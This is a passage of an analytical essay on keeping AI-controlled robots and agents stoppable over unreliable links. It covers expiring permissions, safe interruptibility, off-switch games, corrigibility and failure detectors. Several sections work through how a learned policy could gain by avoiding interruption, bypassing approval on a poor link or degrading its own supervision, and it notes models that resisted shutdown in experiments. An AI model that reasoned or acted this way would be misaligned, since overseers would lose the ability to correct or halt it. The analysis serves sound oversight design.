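Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own legislation.

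The Act doesn't set a maximum time between pressing the button and stopping the machine, or specify what should happen if the signal never arrives. A button that works only over a mobile network could arguably satisfy Article 14 while the network is up, but it would be hard to call the system resilient to faults. An expiring permission is one way to satisfy both articles, though a company could also argue for a local fallback.

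Microsoft has written a related rule for its own AI models, called MAI. It published a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026 and opened a six-week consultation. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must fail at a task if success would seriously violate the code. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that AI systems doing delegated work must also honour shutdown instructions.

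Accepting shutdown helps only if the shutdown instruction reaches the model. Another clause, closer to expiring permission, requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition. Once the model meets that condition, it may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. If the condition is a time limit, the overseer can let the work end by doing nothing.

The draft relies on the model to follow this rule, whereas Petrie's blocks would stop a chip whatever software it was running. A company that wanted a guarantee would have to put the time limit in a separate system that the model can't change. Hennis reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and that a revised version, due towards the end of the year, will guide model development from 2027.

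### Who issues the permissions

No one can renew a robot's permission every second all day, so in practice a program signs the renewals until a person tells it to stop. The renewals then show that the program and the link are working, but not that anyone is watching the robot. The East German railway found the same weakness in its pedal.

A second permission can cover the person. The program signs renewals only if its supervisor has pressed a button within the last H seconds. If the supervisor falls ill, the robot stops no later than

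H + L + ε + S

after the last press. With the one-minute limit that US rules set for locomotive operators, and the 10-second permission from before, that is about 72 seconds. The two limits can differ because links fail much more often than supervisors do.

The people who control the signing key can also halt every machine that depends on it, without giving a reason, by letting their permission expire. For AI chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that approves or denies renewals according to current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. Such an authority could cut off a company's or country's computing power because of a trade dispute. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently.

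Petrie's answer to theft is to require signatures from several independent parties, and to use different keys for different batches of chips. Against destruction, the authoriser would keep encrypted backups in several places. Sharing the key also limits the power of each party, but the numbers matter. If a permission needs m signatures out of n, then a thief needs m keys to forge one, and a group that wants to halt the machines needs

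n − m + 1

members to refuse. With five parties and m = 3, both take three. With m = 5, forgery is very hard, but any one party can stop everything. With m = 1, no single party can stop anything, but one stolen key is enough to keep the machines running. A majority rule seems a sensible compromise for chips. It would be awkward for a robot that needs a new permission every second, because the signatures would have to come from several places over several links.

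Sharing the key doesn't reduce the power that stopping on silence gives jammers. Advocates can reply that a jammer can stop the robot but can't make it move. That is a good reply when stopping is safe, as it is in a hospital corridor, but a poor one for an aircraft.

### Pressure for longer permissions

An operator notices every needless stop and may lose money because of it. Late stops are rare, and until one causes an accident, a long permission looks as safe as a short one. Operators will therefore tend to ask for a larger L, and each extension will look reasonable. On the Starlink figures, raising L from 6 to 33 seconds would prevent about one stop a day but let the robot travel 54 m farther after the last renewal.

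One remedy is to calculate the maximum length of a permission from the robot's required stopping distance, write it into the safety case and build it into the timing circuit. The overseer could then issue shorter permissions, for example when the robot is near patients, but never longer ones. An operator who found the stops too frequent would have to add a second link or slow the robot.

Halving a robot's speed can more than double how long its permission can last. The robot that had to stop within 40 m could have a permission of at most 19 seconds at 2 m/s. At 1 m/s the limit rises to about 39 seconds, longer than any outage that Fang and colleagues recorded in three months.

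## The objection that a learned policy responds to the link

A base station follows the same handover procedure whether or not a timer is running, but a learned policy may behave differently while one is running. Any stalls and fallbacks that occurred during training helped to shape the policy, and if there were none, nobody knows how it will behave during a stall or fallback.

Sceptics have three arguments for distrusting a learned policy. The first requires only that messages arrive late. The second requires that people or fallbacks interrupted the policy while it was learning. The third makes the strongest assumption, that the policy picks actions by predicting their results, including their effect on its own supervision.

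### Acting on old information

Many robot policies turn the latest observation directly into an action, which works as long as the observation is current. Suppose a cart can move up to 2 cm forwards or backwards in each time step, and its position readings arrive four steps late. A reading of 10 cm means that the cart is now somewhere between 2 and 18 cm, depending on its last four moves. A policy trained on fresh readings will act as if the cart were still at 10 cm.

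The standard remedy is to give the policy its own recent actions as well. If observations arrive d steps late, the policy's input at time t becomes

(s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1))

where s is an observed state and a is an action. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) with the result that this enlarged problem has the same best solution as the delayed one. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), treats the step as the basis of training for delay, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites that receive late reports about their radio channels.

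The drawback is that with k possible actions and a delay of d steps, there are k^d times as many states to learn about. The cart has five actions and a delay of four steps, so it has 5⁴ = 625 times as many.

At 20 decisions a second, four steps last only 0.2 seconds. The 31-second Starlink outage that Fang and colleagues recorded would last 620 steps, and 5⁶²⁰ is about 10⁴³³. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for every state, but no training run could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. This is a reason to set a deadline, because if a fallback takes over after half a second, the policy has to handle only ten steps of delay.

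When delays vary, observations can arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) assumes that the policy uses them in the order they were made. If the third observation arrives before the second, the policy has to wait for the second before using either. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it would be a poor rule for a robot near people because one late message can hold up newer ones.

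Engineers can handle a known delay more directly when they wrote the controller themselves. Seisa and colleagues flew a drone in a mine, using a controller that predicts the drone's motion from an explicit model. They measured the network delay, which averaged 9.5 ms to the server and 6.5 ms back, and put the measurements into the model. A learned policy usually has no such setting to adjust, so its developers have to train it on delayed data.

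### Robots whose policy runs elsewhere

Recent experiments show how much delay matters when developers haven't done this. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, but their simulated robot arm had to handle targets moving at up to 0.2 m/s. Each reported success rate comes from 200 attempts.

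When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut one model's success at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success at grasping a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points. Setting down the bowl is sensitive to delay because the arm has to place it within about 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms.

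Wen and colleagues also compared places where the same model might run. The delays in this table combine measured computing times with assumed network delays, and the plate moves at 0.075 m/s.

| Where the policy runs | Delay (ms) | Success at setting down the bowl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the robot | 73 | 84.5% |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi | 38 | 95.0% |
| Shared server, 5G | 43 | 82.0% |
| Remote cloud server, slow network | 218 | 41.5% |

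The policy did better on the nearby server than on the robot's own computer, so running it remotely isn't harmful in itself. The shared server had almost as short a delay as the nearby one but could respond to each robot only five times a second, which probably explains most of its lower score.

The arm's behavior while it waits also affects success. These models output several movements at a time, so the arm can either hold still until the next batch arrives or carry on with the previous one. In a task of dropping a package into a moving basket, with a 200 ms delay, carrying on raised one model's success from 48.5% to 81.5% and another's from 57% to 92%. It raised a third model's only from 30% to 32%, and could make that model worse at setting down the bowl. Even for one robot arm, then, no single default suited every policy and task. The choice resembles Continue and Halt in the O-RAN standard,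 although here the late message comes from the policy, not an overseer.

In *vla.cpp* (2026), by contrast, a robot running one of the same models succeeded in 9 or 10 of its 10 attempts at every added delay from 0 to 2,000 ms. Ten attempts are too few to reveal a moderate effect, because a policy that succeeds 70% of the time would still succeed in at least 9 of 10 attempts about 15% of the time. A simulation in the same work suggests that the time between observations is a separate problem. The simulated robot succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it made 16 movements before using new images, but in only 19 of 50 when it made 50 movements.

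Training for the delay seems to help. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) describes a robot policy with a slow part that interprets images and instructions and a fast part that controls movement. During training, the designers shifted the slow part's images in time to match the delay expected in use. In simulation, the resulting policy succeeded 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points more often, depending on model size, than one that made the robot wait for each result.

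In these experiments, delay made the policies clumsy, which is a reason to have a local fallback. A policy also needs information about the delay to handle it well, and this is more awkward for designers. If the same link carries the overseer's orders, the policy can also use that information to tell when an order is unlikely to get through. Without that information, a policy can't easily behave differently when unsupervised, but it will probably cope worse with the delay.

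### Learning from interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, or agent, by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a worker has to switch the robot off and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. An attempt to carry a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, which the workers did not intend.

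Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ. A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the robot's own policy approaches the one that would be best without them.

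Whether a method qualifies can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

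where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an operator interrupts the robot in s′, its next action is the one the interruption imposes. Sarsa includes the poor result in its estimate for the action that led to s′, and so learns to avoid places where operators interrupt. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, whatever the operator made the robot do.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the robot can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to the second state. It can earn 1 again in the second state, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving on is better, because earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving on is worth at most

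1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

and Sarsa learns to stay. Q-learning still learns to move on. A small change fixes Sarsa: after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy in place of the forced one.

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states and a robot that keeps trying every action in every state. So θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, must approach 1 during training without reaching it too soon, and the robot has to ignore some interruptions. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot heading for a person. A link that sometimes lost stop orders would have much the same effect as a lower θ, so it need not spoil what the robot learns, but the robot would fail to stop when an order was lost.

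Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy itself instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often train walking robots and drones this way, so the proof may not apply to many current machines. The problem is harder still for groups of robots, because interrupting some learners can change the joint policy that the whole group learns, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

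A fallback that is present in training can also teach a policy to rely on it. Suppose a robot earns 8 by taking a long, safe route. A short route earns 10, but one trip in ten ends in a crash that costs 100. Without a fallback, the short route is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

and the robot learns to take the long one. Now add a fallback that turns every crash into a brief stop, after which the trip still earns 5. The short route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so the robot learns to take it and needs the fallback on every tenth trip. If the fallback fails once in 100 uses, the robot will crash about once in 1,000 trips, whereas on the long route it would not have crashed at all.

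Developers can prevent this by penalising the policy whenever the fallback takes over, as Phan and colleagues did with their rover. The penalty has to reflect the harm the fallback prevented as well as the inconvenience of the stop.

Training can create the same kind of bias in how a robot responds to the link. If the robot receives less reward while following its lost-link plan, training will tend to steer it away from places with poor coverage, which is probably welcome. But training will tend to steer it towards those places if the plan lets it skip a slow approval. Developers could test for this in simulation by changing the coverage map and checking whether the robot's routes change.

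### The off-switch game

The argument from incentives applies only to a policy that weighs the predicted results of its actions. A network that imitates demonstrations of bowl-handling probably doesn't do this in any relevant sense, but an AI agent that plans long tasks may. In experiments, some language models have acted to avoid shutdown when it would stop them from completing a task.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It aims to maximise U but, unlike the human, is unsure of its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

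If the human is rational, she allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as high as both the average of U and 0. If the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, waiting is strictly better than its other options.

The result depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from the human, and waiting is best only if she never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion: when the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that human override hinders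 an agent that treats its goal as settled but can help one with well-founded doubts about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision to switch the robot off, which is evidence that the action was bad, with a random failure such as a lightning strike, which is not. A dropped link is like the lightning strike because it stops the robot from getting an answer but provides no evidence about U.

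### The game with an unreliable link

The original game has no link that can fail, but adding one takes only a little arithmetic. Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot asks and the link works, the human blocks the bad cases, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Let p be the probability that both the request and the reply get through. The value of asking then depends on the default on silence:

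silence means proceed: 8p + 4(1 − p)

silence means stop: 8p

If silence means proceed, asking is better than acting without asking whenever p is above zero. If silence means stop, asking is better only when p exceeds 0.5. When the link is worse than that, a robot that shares the human's goals and could bypass approval would do better on average by not asking.

This threshold depends on how likely the action is to be good. If the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, it changes as follows:

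| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting unasked | Value of asking on a perfect link | Asking is better if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.98 |

A more reliable policy has more reason to bypass a poor link, because it gives up more good actions when it waits for commands that don't arrive. Bypassing the link may be reasonable if the policy's estimate of its reliability is accurate. But a policy that overestimates its reliability, which is the kind that most needs oversight, has the same incentive.

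Neither default is best in every respect. With p = 0.9, treating silence as permission to proceed allows the harmful action in 2% of cases (0.2 × 0.1), while treating it as an order to stop never does. A useful fallback can reduce this conflict. If the robot responds to silence by doing a limited version of the task worth 2, asking is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), and the threshold for p falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

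These figures apply when the human answers correctly, asking carries no penalty, and the robot knows p and can't change it. They also require that the link is no more likely to fail when the action is bad, and that the robot can ask only once. If it could ask again, and each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, two attempts would raise p to 0.64. During a long outage the attempts are not independent, so asking again helps much less.

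The most important assumption is that the robot and the human have the same goals. Suppose instead that training has left the robot with an objective that scores the action at +10 every time, although one case in five still costs the human 20. The human continues to block those cases when the link works. By the robot's own score, asking is now worth

silence means proceed: 8p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 2p

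silence means stop: 8p

Suppose this robot can't act without asking but can affect the link, perhaps by choosing a route through a tunnel. It scores more on a bad link if it may proceed when it gets no reply, and more on a good link if it must stop. This is a strong argument for permission that expires, provided that something other than the policy enforces the expiry. If the robot can act without asking, it scores 10 by doing so and gains nothing from asking under either default.

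### When each side knows something different

Even with shared goals and a perfect link, it isn't always best for an AI to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does. In their example, an AI has a program to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the program is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

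| | Legacy program | Modern program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human does better if the AI runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and the human also learns from the question that the program is modern.

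Better communication can make the AI ask more often or less often. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is one of the best strategies. When messages are more limited, Garber and colleagues prove that the AI asks less often in some games if the human has fewer messages to choose from, and in others if the AI itself has more. They also construct games in which one extra message takes the AI from always asking to almost never asking.

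The games allow a limited choice of messages, all of which arrive, so the results don't apply directly to a stall. But they show that we can't safely assume a policy that defers on a good link will also defer on a poor one. The games last a single round, and the AI acts without being asked only when that raises the human's expected payoff too. An overseer who cares about keeping control as well as the average result would have to give up some of that payoff.

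### Corrigibility and safe shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must:

1. tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report them;
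4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The third requirement applies to a lost link. A corrigible robot would drive back into coverage or report the fault by another route, whereas one that only obeyed orders could keep operating out of range.

Soares and colleagues show that it is hard to make an agent shut down on command through its utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximise. The agent gains by preventing the command if shutting down scores too little, and by provoking it if shutting down scores too much. Making the score the same whether or not the command comes removes both incentives, but the agent then has no reason to keep the shutdown button working unless the button serves another purpose. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi instead ranks deference to humans and preservation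 of the off switch above the task. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this provably meets the criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the goal in terms of any kind of shutdown request made in specified circumstances. That makes it easier to ask for different behaviour during a stall than when the link is working.

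Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent is not harmful on average if three conditions hold: obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience means the agent shuts down with probability 1 when the human requests it. Vigilance means the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. Caution means shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

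A stall can undermine obedience, vigilance and caution. If only a fraction p of stop orders arrive, obedience is at most p, however willing the agent is. To stay vigilant, an overseer with old information may have to request shutdown far more often than necessary. Caution depends on the machine, and Carey and Everitt mention that a system running an electricity network might be dangerous to switch off.

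Expiring permission restores obedience after a bounded delay by having the agent treat silence as a request to stop. It relies heavily on caution because it also causes needless stops. The alternative is for the agent to stop when it should without being told, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. This would work on a dead link, but only if the policy had learned what its overseers value, and they would have no way to correct it if it hadn't.

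### A nearby experiment

A brief search found no experiment in which a learned policy loses its overseer's link. The closest is probably a small simulation in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), where the policy can disable the shutdown signal. An agent on a grid has to reach a target, crossing tiles that sometimes send a shutdown signal. One signal comes through a channel the designers have approved and another through a channel they have not. The agent can press a button to disable either.

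The designers want the agent to block the unapproved signal but accept the approved one. Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, and neither did giving extra rewards for accepting shutdown or hard-coding the agent to accept every approved signal. Hudson's analysis explains that hard-coding fails because an agent that can't refuse the signal gains by making a detour to disable it.

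Hudson's method almost always avoided the problem. It scores each action by how well the agent would do if it refused all shutdown requests, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. Pressing the button then wastes time and gains the agent nothing. But the method discourages the agent from blocking the channel only if blocking it would make the agent do worse at its task. If the shortest route happens to run through a tunnel with no signal, the agent still has no reason to avoid it.

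Stopping on silence should also remove the benefit of the button in this simulation, because an agent that disabled the channel would stop before it reached the target. Hudson didn't test that default.

### Does the fallback need the policy's cooperation?

Engineers reply that the timer in a base station, a Simplex monitor and a circuit that cuts power to the motors are all outside the policy's control, and that if the policy can't change them, its incentives don't matter.

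The reply holds up well for the dangers that a monitor checks. The Simplex guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy picks its actions, so it also covers a policy that has learned to exploit a stall. A policy that jammed the link would only cause its own permission to expire.

The reply is weaker when the fallback takes information from the policy, as Bansal and colleagues' design does with lane markings. It is weaker still when the monitor is itself trained. Saunders and colleagues (2018) trained a network to block an agent's dangerous actions in video games, and in one game the agent found situations where the network failed to block them.

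A policy can also affect the overseer without touching the circuit. She relies partly on the robot's own reports and images to decide whether to renew permission. If these are incomplete, she may keep renewing it when she should stop. An independent camera would help, but it also needs a link.

Soares and colleagues object to the whole approach. They think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently capable system may get around the barrier in a way its designers missed. Engineers can answer that they can verify a brake circuit but can't yet verify what a policy is trying to do. The two positions are compatible, since a designer can train a policy to cooperate and still make sure that safety doesn't depend on its cooperation.

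The strength of the objection depends on what the policy can control. A policy that controls only a robot's wheels has few ways around a circuit that cuts their power. If the policy can also send requests through a hospital's computer system, it may already have requested a medicine delivery from another robot, and stopping the first robot won't cancel that request.

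## Can the local controller tell a late order from no order?

A circuit that cuts power to a robot's motors may be outside the policy's control, but it still needs some sign of when to act. The base station in the 5G drone study had such a sign, but a robot that may receive an unrequested order to stop does not, because it normally receives no such order.

### What silence can convey

Silence can carry information if both sides have agreed what it means. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) sets out the conditions. Suppose an overseer promises to send a stop order whenever something is wrong, and every message arrives within Δ seconds. If the overseer sent nothing at time t, the robot can conclude at t + Δ that all was well at t. But if the overseer or the link can fail, silence could also mean that one of them has failed.

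Extra senders can restore the stronger conclusion. If at most f senders can fail and f + 1 have made the same promise, silence from all of them means that all is well, because at least one was working and would have sent the order. Goren and Moses assume that only senders fail, but the reasoning also covers links if each sender and its link count as one unit. A robot with three overseers, each on its own link, could therefore rule out a lost order if no more than two of the pairs fail together. A power cut that disables all three would break that condition, and so would a link with no upper limit on its delay.

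A missing warning can be deadly. In 2011, lightning damaged a train's communication equipment near Wenzhou, China, and the driver continued at 20 km/h. The control centre did not receive the train's updated status, and a faulty control unit authorised a second train to enter the same track (Cai and Phan, *GeoShield*, 2025). The trains collided, killing 40 people.

GeoShield, a design for railways and power grids, uses regular heartbeats as well as alarms, because an unreliable network can lose an alarm without anyone noticing. Each region's heartbeats carry signed proof that its messages are correct, and the receiver treats missing or late proof as a fault.

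A robot's overseer could likewise put the current order, "continue" or "stop", in every heartbeat. If the link lost one heartbeat, the next would deliver the same order. The robot could then miss a stop order for long only if it missed several heartbeats in a row, and its timer would detect that.

During such a run, how likely is it that an order has gone missing? *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule* (2018) analyses a similar problem, in which a sensor transmits only when its measurement meets some condition. When nothing arrives, the receiver can't determine whether the sensor held back or the channel lost the message, but it can weigh the two if it has the loss rate. For a robot, let s be the chance that the overseer issued a stop order during some period, and ℓ the chance that the link would have lost it. After silence, the chance that there was an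 order is

sℓ / (sℓ + 1 − s)

Silence rules out an order on a perfect link, where ℓ is 0, but adds no information on a dead link, where ℓ is 1 and the chance that an order was sent is still s. If overseers issue one urgent stop a month, at random moments, s for a 31-second outage is about 1 in 84,000. A robot that halts in every such outage will almost never have missed an order, so halting makes sense only if a missed order would be extremely harmful or if outages and emergencies tend to share a cause.

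### The two generals problem

The two sides can't reach complete certainty by acknowledging each other's messages. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using a puzzle they credit to Gray. Two generals camp on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

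The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but can't be sure the message arrived. The second sends an acknowledgement, but can't be sure that it arrived either, and so on. To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that a plan works with k + 1 delivered messages, but that no plan works with k. Whoever sends the last message attacks without finding out whether it arrived. Since the plan must ensure that the generals attack together, the other must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. So the last message was unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. No plan works with zero messages either, because the second general never hears of the attack, so no number of messages is enough.

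The same limit applies when a remote driver and a car exchange control. If the car must give up the steering at the same moment the driver takes it, no sequence of messages over a lossy link can guarantee that both switch or neither does. Designers can avoid needing this guarantee by letting the car steer itself until valid commands arrive.

Stopping is easier because it doesn't require the two sides to act together. The robot can stop as soon as it receives the order, even if the overseer never finds out. If the robot acknowledges the order and the reply gets through, she knows the order arrived. If she gets no reply, she can't tell whether the link lost the order or the acknowledgement, but she can safely repeat the order. With expiring permission, she can also work out from her own clock when the robot must have stopped.

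Halpern and Moses show that weaker kinds of coordination are often possible, such as both sides acting within a set time of each other. People can also share an understanding before communication fails, as licensed drivers do about red lights. A contingency plan filed before take-off works this way, although the pilot and the air traffic controller may be unsure whether the aircraft has started to follow it.

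### Slow or dead?

If a network has no upper limit on delay, waiting can never prove that a silent sender has failed, because its message could still arrive. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) proposes handling this uncertainty by giving each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the other computers it suspects have crashed. The detector may be wrong, and it can later remove a computer from the list.

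Two kinds of property describe how good a detector is:

- Completeness concerns missed failures. Under strong completeness, every working computer eventually suspects every crashed one, and never stops suspecting it.
- Accuracy concerns false alarms. Under strong accuracy, no computer suspects another before it crashes. Under eventual strong accuracy, false alarms about working computers may occur at first but stop after some finite time.

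Completeness and accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. A detector that always suspects every process is complete, and one that never suspects any process is accurate. In a robot, the first would be a timer that never lets it move, and the second would be a timer that never stops it.

Most detectors use heartbeats. Chandra and Toueg describe one that suspects a sender when its heartbeat is overdue, then withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout if the heartbeat arrives. In many real networks, the timeout eventually becomes long enough to prevent false alarms. A robot that has to stop within a fixed distance can't keep extending its timeout, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

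The consequences of a false alarm depend on the rest of the system. Chandra and Toueg's algorithms help computers agree on a value, and a faulty detector may keep them from deciding but can't make them decide on different values. A robot that stops when it receives no commands is protected in the same way if a needless halt only delays its work.

Trouble can also arise when the two sides draw different conclusions. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, waits 40 seconds before declaring a computer unreachable and by default another 300 before evicting its programs. Meanwhile, a computer that has only lost its connection keeps running them, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out. If the programs controlled robots, the central software could count a robot as out of action while it was still moving.

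Isis, an older system that Chandra and Toueg discuss, removes the disagreement by forcing a wrongly suspected computer to crash, which makes the suspicion true. Expiring permission has a similar effect, but the machine stops itself, so nobody has to reach it over the broken link. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when AI agents start other agents, a shutdown signal should pass down from the first agent to the rest. It also recommends a similar time limit for each agent, so that it shuts down by itself if it loses the agent that started it.

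### Choosing the timeout

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, note that a detector that reports a crash an hour late can satisfy the definitions of accuracy and completeness and still be useless. They measure how quickly a detector detects a crash, how often it raises false alarms and how long each false alarm lasts.

They also found a flaw in the usual method, which restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the link holds the sender's last heartbeat in a queue for 31 seconds, the detector notices the crash 31 seconds late. In their alternative, the sender numbers its heartbeats and sends one every η seconds. The detector gives each heartbeat a cut-off, δ seconds after its scheduled sending time, and suspects the sender if neither that heartbeat nor a later one has arrived by then. The sender may crash just after sending a heartbeat.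 The next is then due η seconds later, and its cut-off passes δ seconds after that, so the detection time is at most

η + δ

however long the link delays its messages. This version requires synchronised clocks, though Chen and colleagues have another that doesn't.

In one example, they require detection within 30 seconds and at most one false alarm a month, on a link that loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. Their method gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a cut-off of 20.03 seconds. Three heartbeats can arrive before each cut-off, so a false alarm occurs only if all three are lost or late.

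A moving robot needs a faster detector. Suppose its overseer sends a heartbeat every 0.5 seconds, the link loses 1% of them independently, and the rest arrive within 0.1 seconds. If the detector waits for n missing heartbeats in a row, the average time between false alarms is

0.5 / (0.99 × 0.01ⁿ) seconds

| Missing heartbeats before the alarm | Longest detection time (s) | Average time between false alarms |
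| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 1.1 | 84 minutes |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 days |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 years |

Each extra half-second of waiting makes false alarms 100 times rarer, so four heartbeats would seem plenty.

The last row could be wrong by a factor of about 3,000 on a real link. The calculation follows Chen and colleagues in assuming that the link loses each heartbeat independently, but an outage blocks every heartbeat until it ends. The Starlink connection that Fang and colleagues measured had about five outages a day that lasted two seconds or more, and each would have set off the four-heartbeat alarm. Sending heartbeats more often wouldn't help. A designer has to set the timeout from the lengths of recorded outages, not from the average loss rate.

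More elaborate detectors adjust the timeout to recent conditions. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 detectors on PlanetLab, a network of research computers, and found that none was best everywhere. When detectors had up to 500 ms to detect a crash, one called 2W was the best choice in 12 of 16 combinations of network conditions and accuracy measure. 2W keeps a short history of delays to react to sudden changes and a long one to retain what is normal for the link. With less time, the best choice depended much more on the conditions.

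The choice of accuracy measure also matters. Chen and colleagues describe two detectors that are each right 75% of the time when the sender is working, but one raises four times as many false alarms, each a quarter as long. A robot that takes 30 seconds to restart after every stop would be much better off with the detector that raises fewer, longer alarms.

Some detectors produce a rising level of suspicion instead of a yes-or-no answer, which a robot could use to slow down before it stops. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* argues that the score still comes from missing heartbeats, so it can't reveal why they are missing. Learned detectors have the same problem, and Wang and colleagues note that existing proposals haven't been shown to satisfy Chandra and Toueg's definitions. That is a good reason not to let a learned policy decide whether its own link has failed.

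### Jamming, forgery and replay

The discussion so far has covered only accidental link failures. An attacker who jams the link can trigger the fallback at will, and one who can forge heartbeats or replay recorded ones may be able to prevent it. Cryptography helps much more against forgery and replay than against jamming.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital signature | Accepting messages from an impostor | Genuine messages that are old, late or missing |
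| Sequence number | Accepting the same message twice | Messages delayed in their original order; a missing last message |
| Expiry time | Acting on a permission after it has gone stale | Missing messages; errors in the clock that checks the expiry |

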